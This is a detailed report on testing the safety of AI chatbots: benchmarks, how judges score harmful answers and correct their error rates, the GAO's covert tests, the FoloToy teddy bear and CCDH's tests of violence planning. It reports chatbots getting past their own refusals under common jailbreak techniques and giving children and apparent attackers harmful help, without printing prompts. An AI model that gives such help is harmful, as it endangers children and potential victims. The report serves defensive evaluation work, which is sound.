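| PINT | Attacks, ordinary chats and harmless text that resembles attacks | Filters that detect injections | What the model does with attacks that get through |
| CyberSecEval 4, injection tests | Attacks that rely on altering the system prompt | Model | Finished services, unless someone adapts it |
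| BIPIA | Ordinary requests with instructions planted in outside text | Model, or a service after adaptation | The developer's own documents |
| XSTest | Harmless prompts that look unsafe, and unsafe ones | Model or a broad service | Services with a narrow purpose |
| Moonshot, Garak and Inspect | Software that sends prompts and collects answers | Anything with a suitable endpoint | The developer must set up the comparison of layers |

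The AILuminate prompts could fill the plain column of the six-cell table, though few of them would concern gardening. MLCommons, which produces AILuminate, has also been preparing a jailbreak benchmark that combines such prompts with attack techniques. IMDA expected the benchmark's first full version in 2026 but did not yet know how MLCommons would release it.

GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench* offers more local results. Its August 2026 edition covers 79 models and eight filters. The tests include handling harmful prompts specific to Singapore and, for models using retrieval, declining questions they lack the information to answer. A developer could use it to choose candidates for both layers, but would still have to test the chosen pair together with the service's own prompt and documents.

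The report on Changi Airport's chatbot lists the lack of a standard robustness benchmark for public chatbots as a difficulty, and IMDA likewise sees a shortage of tests for particular sectors, cultures and laws. A universal benchmark for whole services may be impossible because every developer's documents and instructions are different. The comparison can still follow a standard design, with different questions for each service.

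The developer could run most of that comparison with Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's free testing software, by giving it a separate endpoint for each set-up. The foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains how to connect an endpoint, choose the number of prompts and get a grade from A to E. The developer should also download the detailed results. In the invented example, the bare model and the finished service would get the same grade on plain questions, and the developer couldn't tell from that grade that there were 100 unsafe answers in the middle row.

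## How answers are scored and how scores mislead

The count of 100 unsafe answers in that row comes from a judge, which may be a person, a classifier or a language model. The judge's label of "safe" or "unsafe" combines several decisions.

### What a judge has to decide

Suppose the garden chatbot replies to the visitor who wants to poison his neighbour's dog. The judge has to decide whether the chatbot refused, whether the reply was harmful, whether it was accurate and specific enough to help him, and how severe the harm could be. The answers can differ:

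| Reply | Refusal? | Harmful? | Useful to the visitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines and suggests talking to the neighbour | Yes | No | No |
| Apologises, then explains a method | Only in its opening | Yes | Yes |
| Agrees cheerfully but gives no details | No | Hardly | No |
| Agrees and gives a method that would not work | No | Perhaps | No |
| States that the catalogue does not cover the subject | Not because of the harm | No | No |
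| Explains how to keep slug killer away from dogs | No | No | No |

A program that searches for refusal phrases would mark an answer as safe if it apologised and then gave a harmful method, and would count an answer that agreed but gave nothing harmful as a successful attack. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) scores refusal and unsafe compliance separately, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. A simple phrase matcher labelled fewer than 1 per cent of the same answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. Goh and colleagues found that language models detected refusals best in their pilot, where one judge had to assess answers from two chatbots that responded quite differently.

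A simple rate of harmful answers also gives an insult the same weight as instructions for a poisoning. GovTech's list of risks therefore divides some categories by severity, for example separating derogatory stereotypes from calls for violence. *Chain of Risk* (2026) scores severity from 1 to 5 and counts answers above a threshold as unsafe. Publishing the original scores as well would show whether most failures were borderline or serious.

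### Unwilling or unable

A model that refuses only because it lacks information may answer once the documents contain it, so Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted unwillingness and inability separately in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sort 4,065 apparent refusals into those based on safety, those based on missing information, and others.

Two people checked 100 of these labels. They agreed with each other on 92 per cent and with Claude on about 85 per cent. In almost all the disagreements with Claude, they thought the response was not a refusal. For instance, one model apologised for having no documents and then answered from general knowledge. Other responses gave both reasons for declining, which a judge limited to one label cannot record. The garden shop could let its judge mark both.

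*Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a test for models that take sound and video, also has its judges record whether the model understood the request. A model that would not refuse a harmful question may still give a harmless answer if it misunderstands the question.

### Inflated success counts

Scoring errors can also make attacks look more effective than they are. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a claim that translating harmful questions into another language worked 43 per cent of the time on GPT-4. Most of the answers they got were vacuous or incoherent. Several earlier papers had counted any answer without an explicit refusal as a success.

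StrongREJECT, their alternative, has a language model score each answer by the rule

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge gives two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how specific the answer is and one for how convincing it is, and the formula uses both rescaled to 0 to 1. An answer that agrees to help but contains nothing useful therefore scores about the same as a refusal.

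Five paid labellers rated 1,361 answers, which came from four models and 17 attack methods. Souly and colleagues compared several automated judges with the labellers' median ratings:

| Automated judge | Average error, on a scale of 0 to 1 | Correlation with people's ranking of the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a harm scale | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.16 | −0.10 |
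| HarmBench's classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT's rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |

Phrase matching overestimated how well the attacks worked by almost half the scale, and it tended to rank weaker attacks above stronger ones. The moderation service underestimated how well they worked, perhaps because an answer can explain something dangerous in polite language.

Attacks that prevent refusals often make the answers worse. In 2024, Souly and colleagues applied 37 attack methods to a model that had no safety tuning and so did not refuse. The methods that had best prevented refusals in other models tended to produce poorer answers from this one, and they also lowered GPT-4o's scores on ordinary exam questions. Cunningham and colleagues later saw similar losses with disguised requests. Souly and colleagues measured refusals by phrase matching, so the exact relationship between preventing refusals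 and answer quality is uncertain.

The models were unsafe even though individual attacks were weak. When Souly and colleagues took the best-scoring attack for each question, GPT-4o's average score was 0.95. Choosing the highest of dozens of scores also picks out some answers that the judge mistakenly scored too high, but that is unlikely to explain an average so close to the maximum.

A convincing answer may still be wrong, but accuracy is easier to judge when the correct answer is available. When Claude Opus 4.7 checked accuracy against *RAG-Safety-Bench*'s reference answers, it matched human labels on 95 to 96 of 100 responses. It returned no label for about 5 per cent of the responses, and the researchers counted those as inaccurate, which may have slightly lowered the reported rates.

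### How far judges agree

Two judges that flag almost nothing will agree on almost everything. Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing their agreement with what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each one flags answers. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

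*RAG-Safety-Bench* used Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and ShieldGemma as its three safety judges. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma. Llama Guard flagged 14.1 per cent of all responses and ShieldGemma 16.9 per cent, so they would agree about 74 per cent of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.47 means they agreed on about 86 per cent of responses, but both flagged fewer than four in ten of the responses that at least one of them flagged.

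ShieldGemma, Llama Guard and WildGuard flagged similar totals but differed widely by subject. ShieldGemma flagged 0.2 per cent of responses about fraud, while Llama Guard flagged 14.8 and WildGuard 16.2. On chemical weapons, ShieldGemma flagged 33 per cent, about twice as many as either of the others. It applied four policies, on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material, and fraud fits none of them well. A majority vote to flag a response about fraud therefore almost always required both Llama Guard and WildGuard to flag it. The main pattern across the benchmark's conditions was still similar with every judge, so it is more trustworthy than the exact rates.

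Using more judges does not necessarily make scores more reliable. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) had three language models, two of them small (4 and 8 billion parameters), label about 280,000 answers. All three agreed on only about 22 per cent of the answers, whereas three judges picking between two labels at random would agree on 25 per cent. Some of the scoring rules may have allowed more than two labels, which would make agreement less likely, but a majority vote among such judges is still weak evidence.

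How a judge breaks down its decision also seems to matter. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. JADES, which splits a harmful question into weighted parts and scores each part, did best on both. It wrongly counted 5.8 per cent of the failed attacks as successful in one set and 3.9 per cent in the other. StrongREJECT came second. The study has a single author and uses only English answers. JADES's developers created one of the sets, but JADES also did best on the other.

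Mu's second set contains 330 answers with no outright refusals, and people judged 73 of them to be successful attacks. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives one overall verdict, classified 85.5 per cent of the answers correctly. Its published scores imply that it flagged 85 answers, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 successful attacks. It would report a success rate of 25.8 per cent, close to the true 22.1 per cent, because the missed attacks offset many of the wrong flags. A developer who used its flags to decide what to repair would waste more than a third of the effort on answers that were not successful attacks.

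### Correcting the rate

When the errors don't cancel, a tester can correct the overall rate by estimating how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of harmless answers that it correctly leaves unflagged. The observed rate combines correct flags with false alarms:

$$\text{observed} = \text{true}\times\text{sensitivity} + (1-\text{true})\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

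Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the formula for language-model judges.

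Suppose a judge flags 8 per cent of the garden chatbot's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimated true rate is

$$\frac{0.08+0.95-1}{0.90+0.95-1} = \frac{0.03}{0.85} \approx 3.5\%$$

In a test of 400 answers, the judge would flag 32, about 13 of them harmful and 19 harmless. When harm is rare, even a judge that seldom flags harmless answers produces mostly false alarms.

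When harmful answers are rare, small errors in the judge's estimated specificity can change the corrected rate substantially. The estimate would fall to 1.2 per cent if specificity were really 0.93 and rise to 5.7 per cent if it were 0.97. If the judge had flagged only 4 per cent of answers, the formula would give a negative rate, which means that false alarms alone could explain all the flags. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty about the judge. With 400 test answers, plus 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers labelled by humans, the interval for the example runs from zero to about 9 per cent. Their method for allocating the labelling work would select about eight times as many harmless answers as harmful ones, because errors in specificity affect this estimate most.

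The formula's denominator, often called $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to harm. The closer a poor judge's $J$ is to zero, the more the correction magnifies small errors in the other figures.

The correction can also fail when the judge is more accurate on one system than on another. Suppose the bare model and the garden service both give harmful answers 3.5 per cent of the time. The judge's specificity is 0.95 on the bare model's answers but only 0.90 on the service's, because the service quotes safety leaflets full of alarming words. The judge then flags 8 per cent of the bare model's answers and 12.8 per cent of the service's. Correcting both rates with a specificity of 0.95 gives 3.5 and 9.2 per cent, which widens the gap from 4.8 to 5.7 percentage points even though the true rates are equal.

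Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this with biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded any advantage for Gemma. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but gave an interval too wide to be useful. The same arithmetic applies to safety answers, and the six-cell comparison depends on this kind of difference, so the tester needs human labels from each set-up.

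### Harm that depends on the service

Even accurate error rates are of little use if the judge applies the wrong definition of harm. Goh and colleagues warn that general safety classifiers detect obvious dangers but often miss answers that break a service's own limits. For example, a paragraph recommending a medicine may contain no violence, abuse or crime but still be unqualified medical advice, depending on who is asking, what the service is for and whether a clinician checks the answer.

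Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found that language models also judge safety inconsistently. They had six models judge GPT-4o-mini's answers to 300 requests for automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance, and to 56 requests about violence, crime and similar subjects. The judges were more reliable on the second group. On the first, Claude Haiku 4.5, unlike the other five judges, called most answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice.

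Consistent labels did not show that a model was judging safety well. After Google Translate put the answers into five other languages, Command A's safety labels for the advice answers matched across languages 98.7 per cent of the time. Its agreement beyond chance was only 0.09, because it gave nearly all of those answers the same label. GPT-4o-mini never varied its safety label when judging its own answers.

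*RAG-Safety-Bench* excluded specialised advice partly because the category is often poorly defined, so its kappa values do not measure agreement on that category. GovTech's definition of medical content includes any discussion of symptoms or treatment. By that definition, the garden chatbot would fail for telling the dog owner to watch for signs of poisoning and ring a vet.

The shop needs a narrower written rule. It could allow the chatbot to repeat a leaflet's warnings and recommend a vet, but not to suggest a treatment or a dose. The judge should receive this rule with examples of permitted and forbidden answers. For medical advice, the judge may also need a reference, such as the list of drugs unsafe in pregnancy, since a false claim can sound professional.

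### Checking a judge against people

The human labellers should work from the same rule as the judge and not see its verdicts. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, one person labelled 185 answers this way, including English, Chinese and mixed-language ones. Agreement between the person and the judge on unsafe compliance had a kappa of 0.86. But with only one labeller, we can't tell how much people would disagree about the labels.

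In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in chatbots, two people labelled each of 90 responses. Agreement (kappa) was 0.76 between people and 0.71 between people and the judge. The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, although 90 responses are too few to detect a modest difference. If people disagree widely, the developer should clarify the rule before blaming the judge.

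Which answers people label matters as much as how many. Suppose the shop's staff read all 32 answers the judge flagged and a random quarter of the 368 it didn't. They find 13 harmful answers among the flagged and one among the 92 unflagged. If they count only the answers they read, the judge caught 13 of 14 harmful answers, a sensitivity of 93 per cent. But each unflagged answer they read represents four, so the best estimate is that the judge missed four harmful answers and has a sensitivity of 13 in 17, or 76 per cent.

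This reading also gives an estimate of the harm rate, 17 in 400 or 4.3 per cent, without the correction formula. The estimate is still imprecise because it depends heavily on the one missed answer. The number of harmful answers could plausibly be from 14 to a little over 30.

People may not need a judge to estimate how often a rare harm occurs. Lee and colleagues compared estimating the rate directly from human labels with using the labels to correct a judge's estimate. Their result implies that, in the earlier example, labelling a random sample by hand would give about half the variance of the corrected estimate for the same number of human labels, even if the judge scored unlimited answers. A judge is still useful for finding failures to repair and for running frequent checks.

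### What to report

Fiedler recommends that reports state whether a score is raw or corrected, how the correction works, and what the confidence intervals include. They should also give the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each system being compared. If these figures show that the judge is weak or that its accuracy differs between systems, the report should make a weaker claim instead of using the most favourable correction.

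A safety report should also give the judge's exact model version and instructions, the definition of harm, and the number of people who checked the judge's labels. It should explain how the testers treated partial answers, missing labels and ties between judges. It should count refusals, failures to find information and harmful answers separately, and show how severe the harmful ones were.

For the garden shop, a useful entry might state that the judge flagged 32 of 400 answers, and that staff confirmed 13 of them as harmful and found one more among 92 unflagged answers. It would give the estimate of 4.3 per cent with its range and describe the worst confirmed answer in general terms. It would also record how many of the remaining answers were refusals because of the harm, and how many were refusals only because the catalogue had nothing on the subject.

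## What tests of public services have found

Outsiders who test a public service see only its final answers, but they test the same service the public uses, including parts that a laboratory copy might leave out.

### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, reports that all four supplied information that could help someone carry out an attack. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to a mass-casualty scenario and the other two to an economic-damage scenario, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

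The investigators triggered safeguards on all four platforms, including refusals, removal of information and the suspension of an account. They bypassed these safeguards with common techniques and got a plan from each platform in less than 12 hours. GAO adds that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

Some of those safeguards acted too late. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, but GAO could not tell whether these removals were safety measures or errors. Deleting an answer the user has already read may show that monitoring works, but it doesn't prevent the model from answering a harmful request.

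GAO checked the answers more thoroughly than an automated judge could, using research, site visits and interviews with experts. It found the plans largely viable despite some factual mistakes. However, MeriTalk reports that the investigators had assembled these finished plans from the platforms' responses, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI objected that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the rest. GAO pointed to its methodology and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack.

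The investigators and the companies were partly counting different things. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that OpenAI identified three responses that fell short of its policies. If those three were among the 325 responses OpenAI reviewed, the failure rate was under 1 per cent. Kevin Walsh of GAO described a similar conversation with one company, which he did not name. Its representatives had reviewed more than 300 prompts and found that a third of the answers were benign, a third were refusals and others steered the user towards something less harmful. Walsh replied that the investigators had still got what they were after.

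Both accounts can be true. A person planning harm needs only a few useful answers, and can combine them with others that look acceptable on their own. A judge that scores each response separately would miss that combination. But the more an investigator adds from other sources, the less the finished plan shows about the chatbot, so OpenAI's request for a clearer breakdown was reasonable.

### What the companies replied

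Anthropic's main complaint was that GAO had no comparison group working without a chatbot. GAO wrote in its summary that the information was not new, but that the platforms put it together "within hours, rather than weeks or months". Nobody in the study did the same work with an ordinary search engine, so the tests do not establish that the platforms saved that much time. IBTimes UK reports that GAO agreed a controlled comparison would be useful but considered it outside the investigation's scope.

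The missing comparison matters a great deal for estimating how much danger the chatbots add, but less for judging their safeguards. If a provider has trained a model to withhold certain help and the model gives it anyway, the safeguard has failed, even if the user could have found the same facts in a library.

GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that its results could not be used to compare platforms. It tested each platform once, and the scenarios differed. GAO also withheld which company's product produced which results, so a developer could not use the report to choose an underlying model.

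The companies also pointed out that the tested versions were old. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists them as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests.

OpenAI offered some evidence for this. It sent the requests behind the 325 responses to its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and suggested safer alternatives. Astra also refused the prompts that had led to the three responses OpenAI considered failures. IBTimes UK notes that no outsider has verified the exercise. The requests were also fixed, whereas GAO's investigators could adapt to each refusal. The replay is good evidence that Astra handles those requests better, but little evidence of how many hours the investigators would have needed with the new model.

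Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* reports that Anthropic asked for more detail so it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. GAO had withheld the prompts from its public report to keep others from copying them. This is a sensible precaution, but it also stops independent researchers from checking whether the fixes work.

SpaceXAI, which operates Grok, said in its defence that it varies moderation by account type, and that the paid US accounts GAO had used carried a lower risk than free or foreign ones. The same model may therefore answer differently depending on the account, so a developer who tests it through a personal subscription can't assume that a business account will have the same checks.

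All four services were run by the companies that trained the models. Each company also wrote the system prompt, ran the filters and could examine the account, so the tests show that control over every layer does not remove the problem. The tests included no wrapped services, so they do not show whether those are safer or less safe. A wrapped service adds documents and instructions that can weaken refusals, but a chatbot that keeps to gardening and limits each visitor to a few messages might have been harder for the investigators to use.

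### A toy bear running on someone else's model

Kumma, a talking teddy bear, is a case much closer to the garden shop's. Its maker, FoloToy of Singapore, built it on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Steps In After FoloToy's AI Teddy Bear Talks Inappropriate Sexual Topics*. The US consumer group PIRG bought it and three other AI toys for its annual safety survey. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) note in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* that companies market such toys for children aged 3 to 12, although OpenAI and other firms do not recommend their own chatbots for children.

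Some of the toys gave advice on where a child could find matches or knives. Combs (2025) reports that Kumma also explained how to light a match and discussed sexual subjects in depth, in conversations that lasted more than ten minutes. PIRG's researchers raised one topic themselves, according to the AFP story *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, published by eNCA, but Murray and colleagues found that a toy would also introduce sexual ideas they had not mentioned. They concluded that the toys' safeguards varied in effectiveness and could sometimes fail entirely.

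The published findings describe conversations, not attacks using injected instructions. How serious they are also depends heavily on the audience. An adult may reasonably ask ChatGPT how to strike a match to light a candle, and a refusal would be irritating. The same answer is dangerous when a teddy bear gives it to a four-year-old. GPT-4o may have responded much as OpenAI trained it to respond to adults, in which case FoloToy's failure was not adding enough restrictions.

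Alternatively, FoloToy's additions may have made the model more permissive. A system prompt that asks for a playful companion who keeps the conversation going could plausibly do this. Tests of the finished toy alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days of PIRG's report. In a statement in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI said that its policies forbid any use of its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise anyone under 18. It said it monitors and enforces these rules for every developer using its interface. A named spokesperson gave NPR the same reason for the suspension (Michigan Public, 2025).

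FoloToy stopped selling its products and announced a safety audit, then put the bear back on sale after about a week. It is unclear which model the bear used by then. AFP found that FoloToy's website named Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Particle.news' *AI Teddy Bear Returns to Sale as Confusion Grows* reports that the magazine Futurism saw GPT-5.1 among the options on the bear's portal, and that neither FoloToy nor OpenAI had confirmed that OpenAI had restored access.

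PIRG retested FoloToy's bear in December. It no longer taught children to light matches or talked about sexual kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy quotes PIRG's phrase "better behaved" on its website. The result is encouraging for this toy. But FoloToy said it had upgraded both its content moderation and its child-safety rules, and it had probably changed the model too, so other toymakers cannot tell from the retest which change to copy.

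### Ten chatbots and users who said they were 13

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, ran a larger test with CNN in November and December 2025. It covered ten chatbots, some of them model providers' own products and some built by other companies. Cueto's *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* describes how the test used fake profiles, some of them of minors, and 18 scenarios in which a user seemed to be planning violence.

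Eight of the ten chatbots tested were willing to help users plan violent attacks, according to *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably tried to talk the user out of the attack.

Snap launched My AI on OpenAI's technology, yet it refused more dependably than ChatGPT in these tests. Microsoft's Copilot, which also relies on OpenAI's models, was among the eight that helped. For developers, this means that wrapping a model in another product does not reliably make it safer or less safe. My AI may have benefited from stricter instructions, better filters, a different model version or a narrower range of permitted topics. Comparing finished products can't separate these causes or rule out that My AI refuses too many requests in general.

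### Which failures involved injected instructions

News reports often call any harmful answer a jailbreak or an injection. The public tests differ a good deal in what the testers did:

| Test | Who ran the service | What the testers did |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | The model's provider | Deliberately worked around refusals |
| PIRG's test of Kumma | A developer using another company's model | Talked with the toy, sometimes at length |
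| CCDH and CNN | Providers and other developers | Posed as users planning violence |

Only GAO's investigators clearly set out to defeat the safeguards, and they typed their requests themselves. None of the published descriptions includes commands that a third party placed in a document, a web page or another person's message. Evidence for that kind of injection still comes mainly from experiments that researchers controlled, such as the study in which a program altered patients' requests for medical advice.

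Indirect injection may still be common in public services, because outside testers can seldom plant text in a company's documents, and doing so without permission could expose real customers to it. The tests do show that a harmful answer is poor evidence of an injection. Before blaming a planted review, the garden shop should ask the chatbot the same question with the review removed. If the chatbot still explains how to poison the dog, a filter for injected commands would not have helped.

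### What a provider can detect and cut off

A usage policy is a contract term, so it restricts what the developer may do but does not change the model's output. Providers also monitor for violations. In an older GAO technology assessment, companies that train models said they watched for improper use after release, and one said it collected information from users who broke its rules and restricted their access.

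The bear is a useful test of such monitoring because the provider receives the assembled prompt, and the prompt for a children's toy is likely to mention children somewhere. Sexual content in the same conversation should be fairly easy for a classifier to detect. Yet OpenAI acted after PIRG had published its findings. Its systems may have missed the conversations, its staff may not have acted on the flags, or FoloToy's prompts may have given little sign that the users were children. OpenAI's statement does not establish which of these happened, and the company did not disclose the terms of the suspension.

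Other failures are harder for a provider to detect. It doesn't know who wrote each part of the prompt, and it may not know that the user is a child or that a medical supplier's page is open to everyone. In a wrapped service, the account belongs to the developer rather than the user. SpaceXAI can treat a paying individual as a lower risk, but one business account may carry messages from thousands of people it doesn't know.

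Suspension is imprecise for the same reason. If one visitor to the garden shop spends an evening trying to get poisoning advice, the shop can block him, but a provider that sees only the shop's account may have to either ignore him or cut off every customer. The shop could reduce this problem by sending an anonymous identifier for each visitor, so that the provider can report who caused the trouble.

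Cutting off a developer also doesn't fix the product. The bear was back on sale within about a week, apparently with another company's model available. OpenAI had withdrawn its own model but couldn't control what FoloToy sold next. Only a regulator, or shops refusing to stock the toy, could do that.

### How European law divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives duties to both sides. It uses the word "provider" both for a company that supplies a general-purpose model and for one that builds an AI system and offers it under its own name. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. The garden shop would be the provider of its chatbot if it built the service itself, and normally a deployer if it licensed a finished one from a software firm.

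The supplier of a general-purpose model must document it and tell companies building on it about its capabilities and limits. If the Act classes the model as a systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models, the supplier must also run adversarial tests on it, reduce the risks found and report serious incidents.

The duties of the builder of a finished system depend on the system's purpose. Systems in the Act's high-risk categories, such as those that screen job applicants, need risk management, human oversight and testing for accuracy and security. An ordinary shop chatbot falls outside those categories, and its builder's clearest duty is to let people know they are talking to a machine.

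The Act does not clearly cover the question about the neighbour's dog. Poisoning advice for one visitor is hardly a systemic risk, and a gardening chatbot is not a high-risk system. The Act requires the model's supplier to give the shop information, but it does not specify which of them must stop this answer. General consumer and product-safety law may still apply, but the contract between the two companies may matter more.

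### Where the main burden should fall

One argument for making the model's provider responsible for blocking these attacks is that only the provider can retrain a closed model or build filters that use its activations. Each improvement then reaches every service that uses the model. A provider can also notice the same attack across many customers, while a small business may see it only once. The GAO tests strengthen this argument. Companies with large safety teams and control of every layer could not keep investigators out for 12 hours, so it would be unreasonable to expect a small business to do it. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) had already warned that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse and that safeguards needed continuous development, which few small developers can afford.

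Providers also profit from selling access, so a provider that sells to a toymaker has some reason to ask, before the toy goes on sale, how the maker tested it with children's conversations.

The argument for putting the burden on the developer is that it knows its service and users better than the provider does. FoloToy knew that its customers were buying the bear for children. The garden shop knows which documents it retrieves, who can edit them and what a customer legitimately needs to learn about slug killer. A provider that tried to prevent every harm of this kind would have to train the model for the most vulnerable user it could imagine, and the model would then wrongly refuse adults' questions about matches and kitchen knives. The developer also decides whether to release the service, and can delay a launch after a bad test that the provider may not hear about.

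This argument is strongest when the harm depends on the audience or the documents, as it clearly did with Kumma. It is much weaker for information that no service should give anyone. Nothing about a shop's customers could make it acceptable to help with a mass-casualty attack, so the provider has little excuse for leaving that protection to the shop. OpenAI's distinction between hard rules and adjustable defaults suggests roughly the same division of responsibility.

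Responsibility for planted instructions is hard to assign to one party, because the developer let the text in and the provider's model followed it. Holding only the developer responsible would reduce the pressure to train models that resist such text, while holding only the provider responsible would let developers paste strangers' words into the system prompt without consequence. A contract could reasonably require the developer to label outside text correctly and the provider to publish how well its model resists injected commands under those labels.

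The two companies also need a way to share evidence. Anthropic could not readily reproduce GAO's results without more detail, and a provider would have the same trouble with a complaint that "the chatbot told someone how to poison a dog". The garden shop should save the full assembled prompt for each reported failure, remove the customer's personal details and send it privately to the provider. The shop's staff can fix the review or the system prompt the same afternoon, and the provider can check whether the model fails the same way for anyone else.
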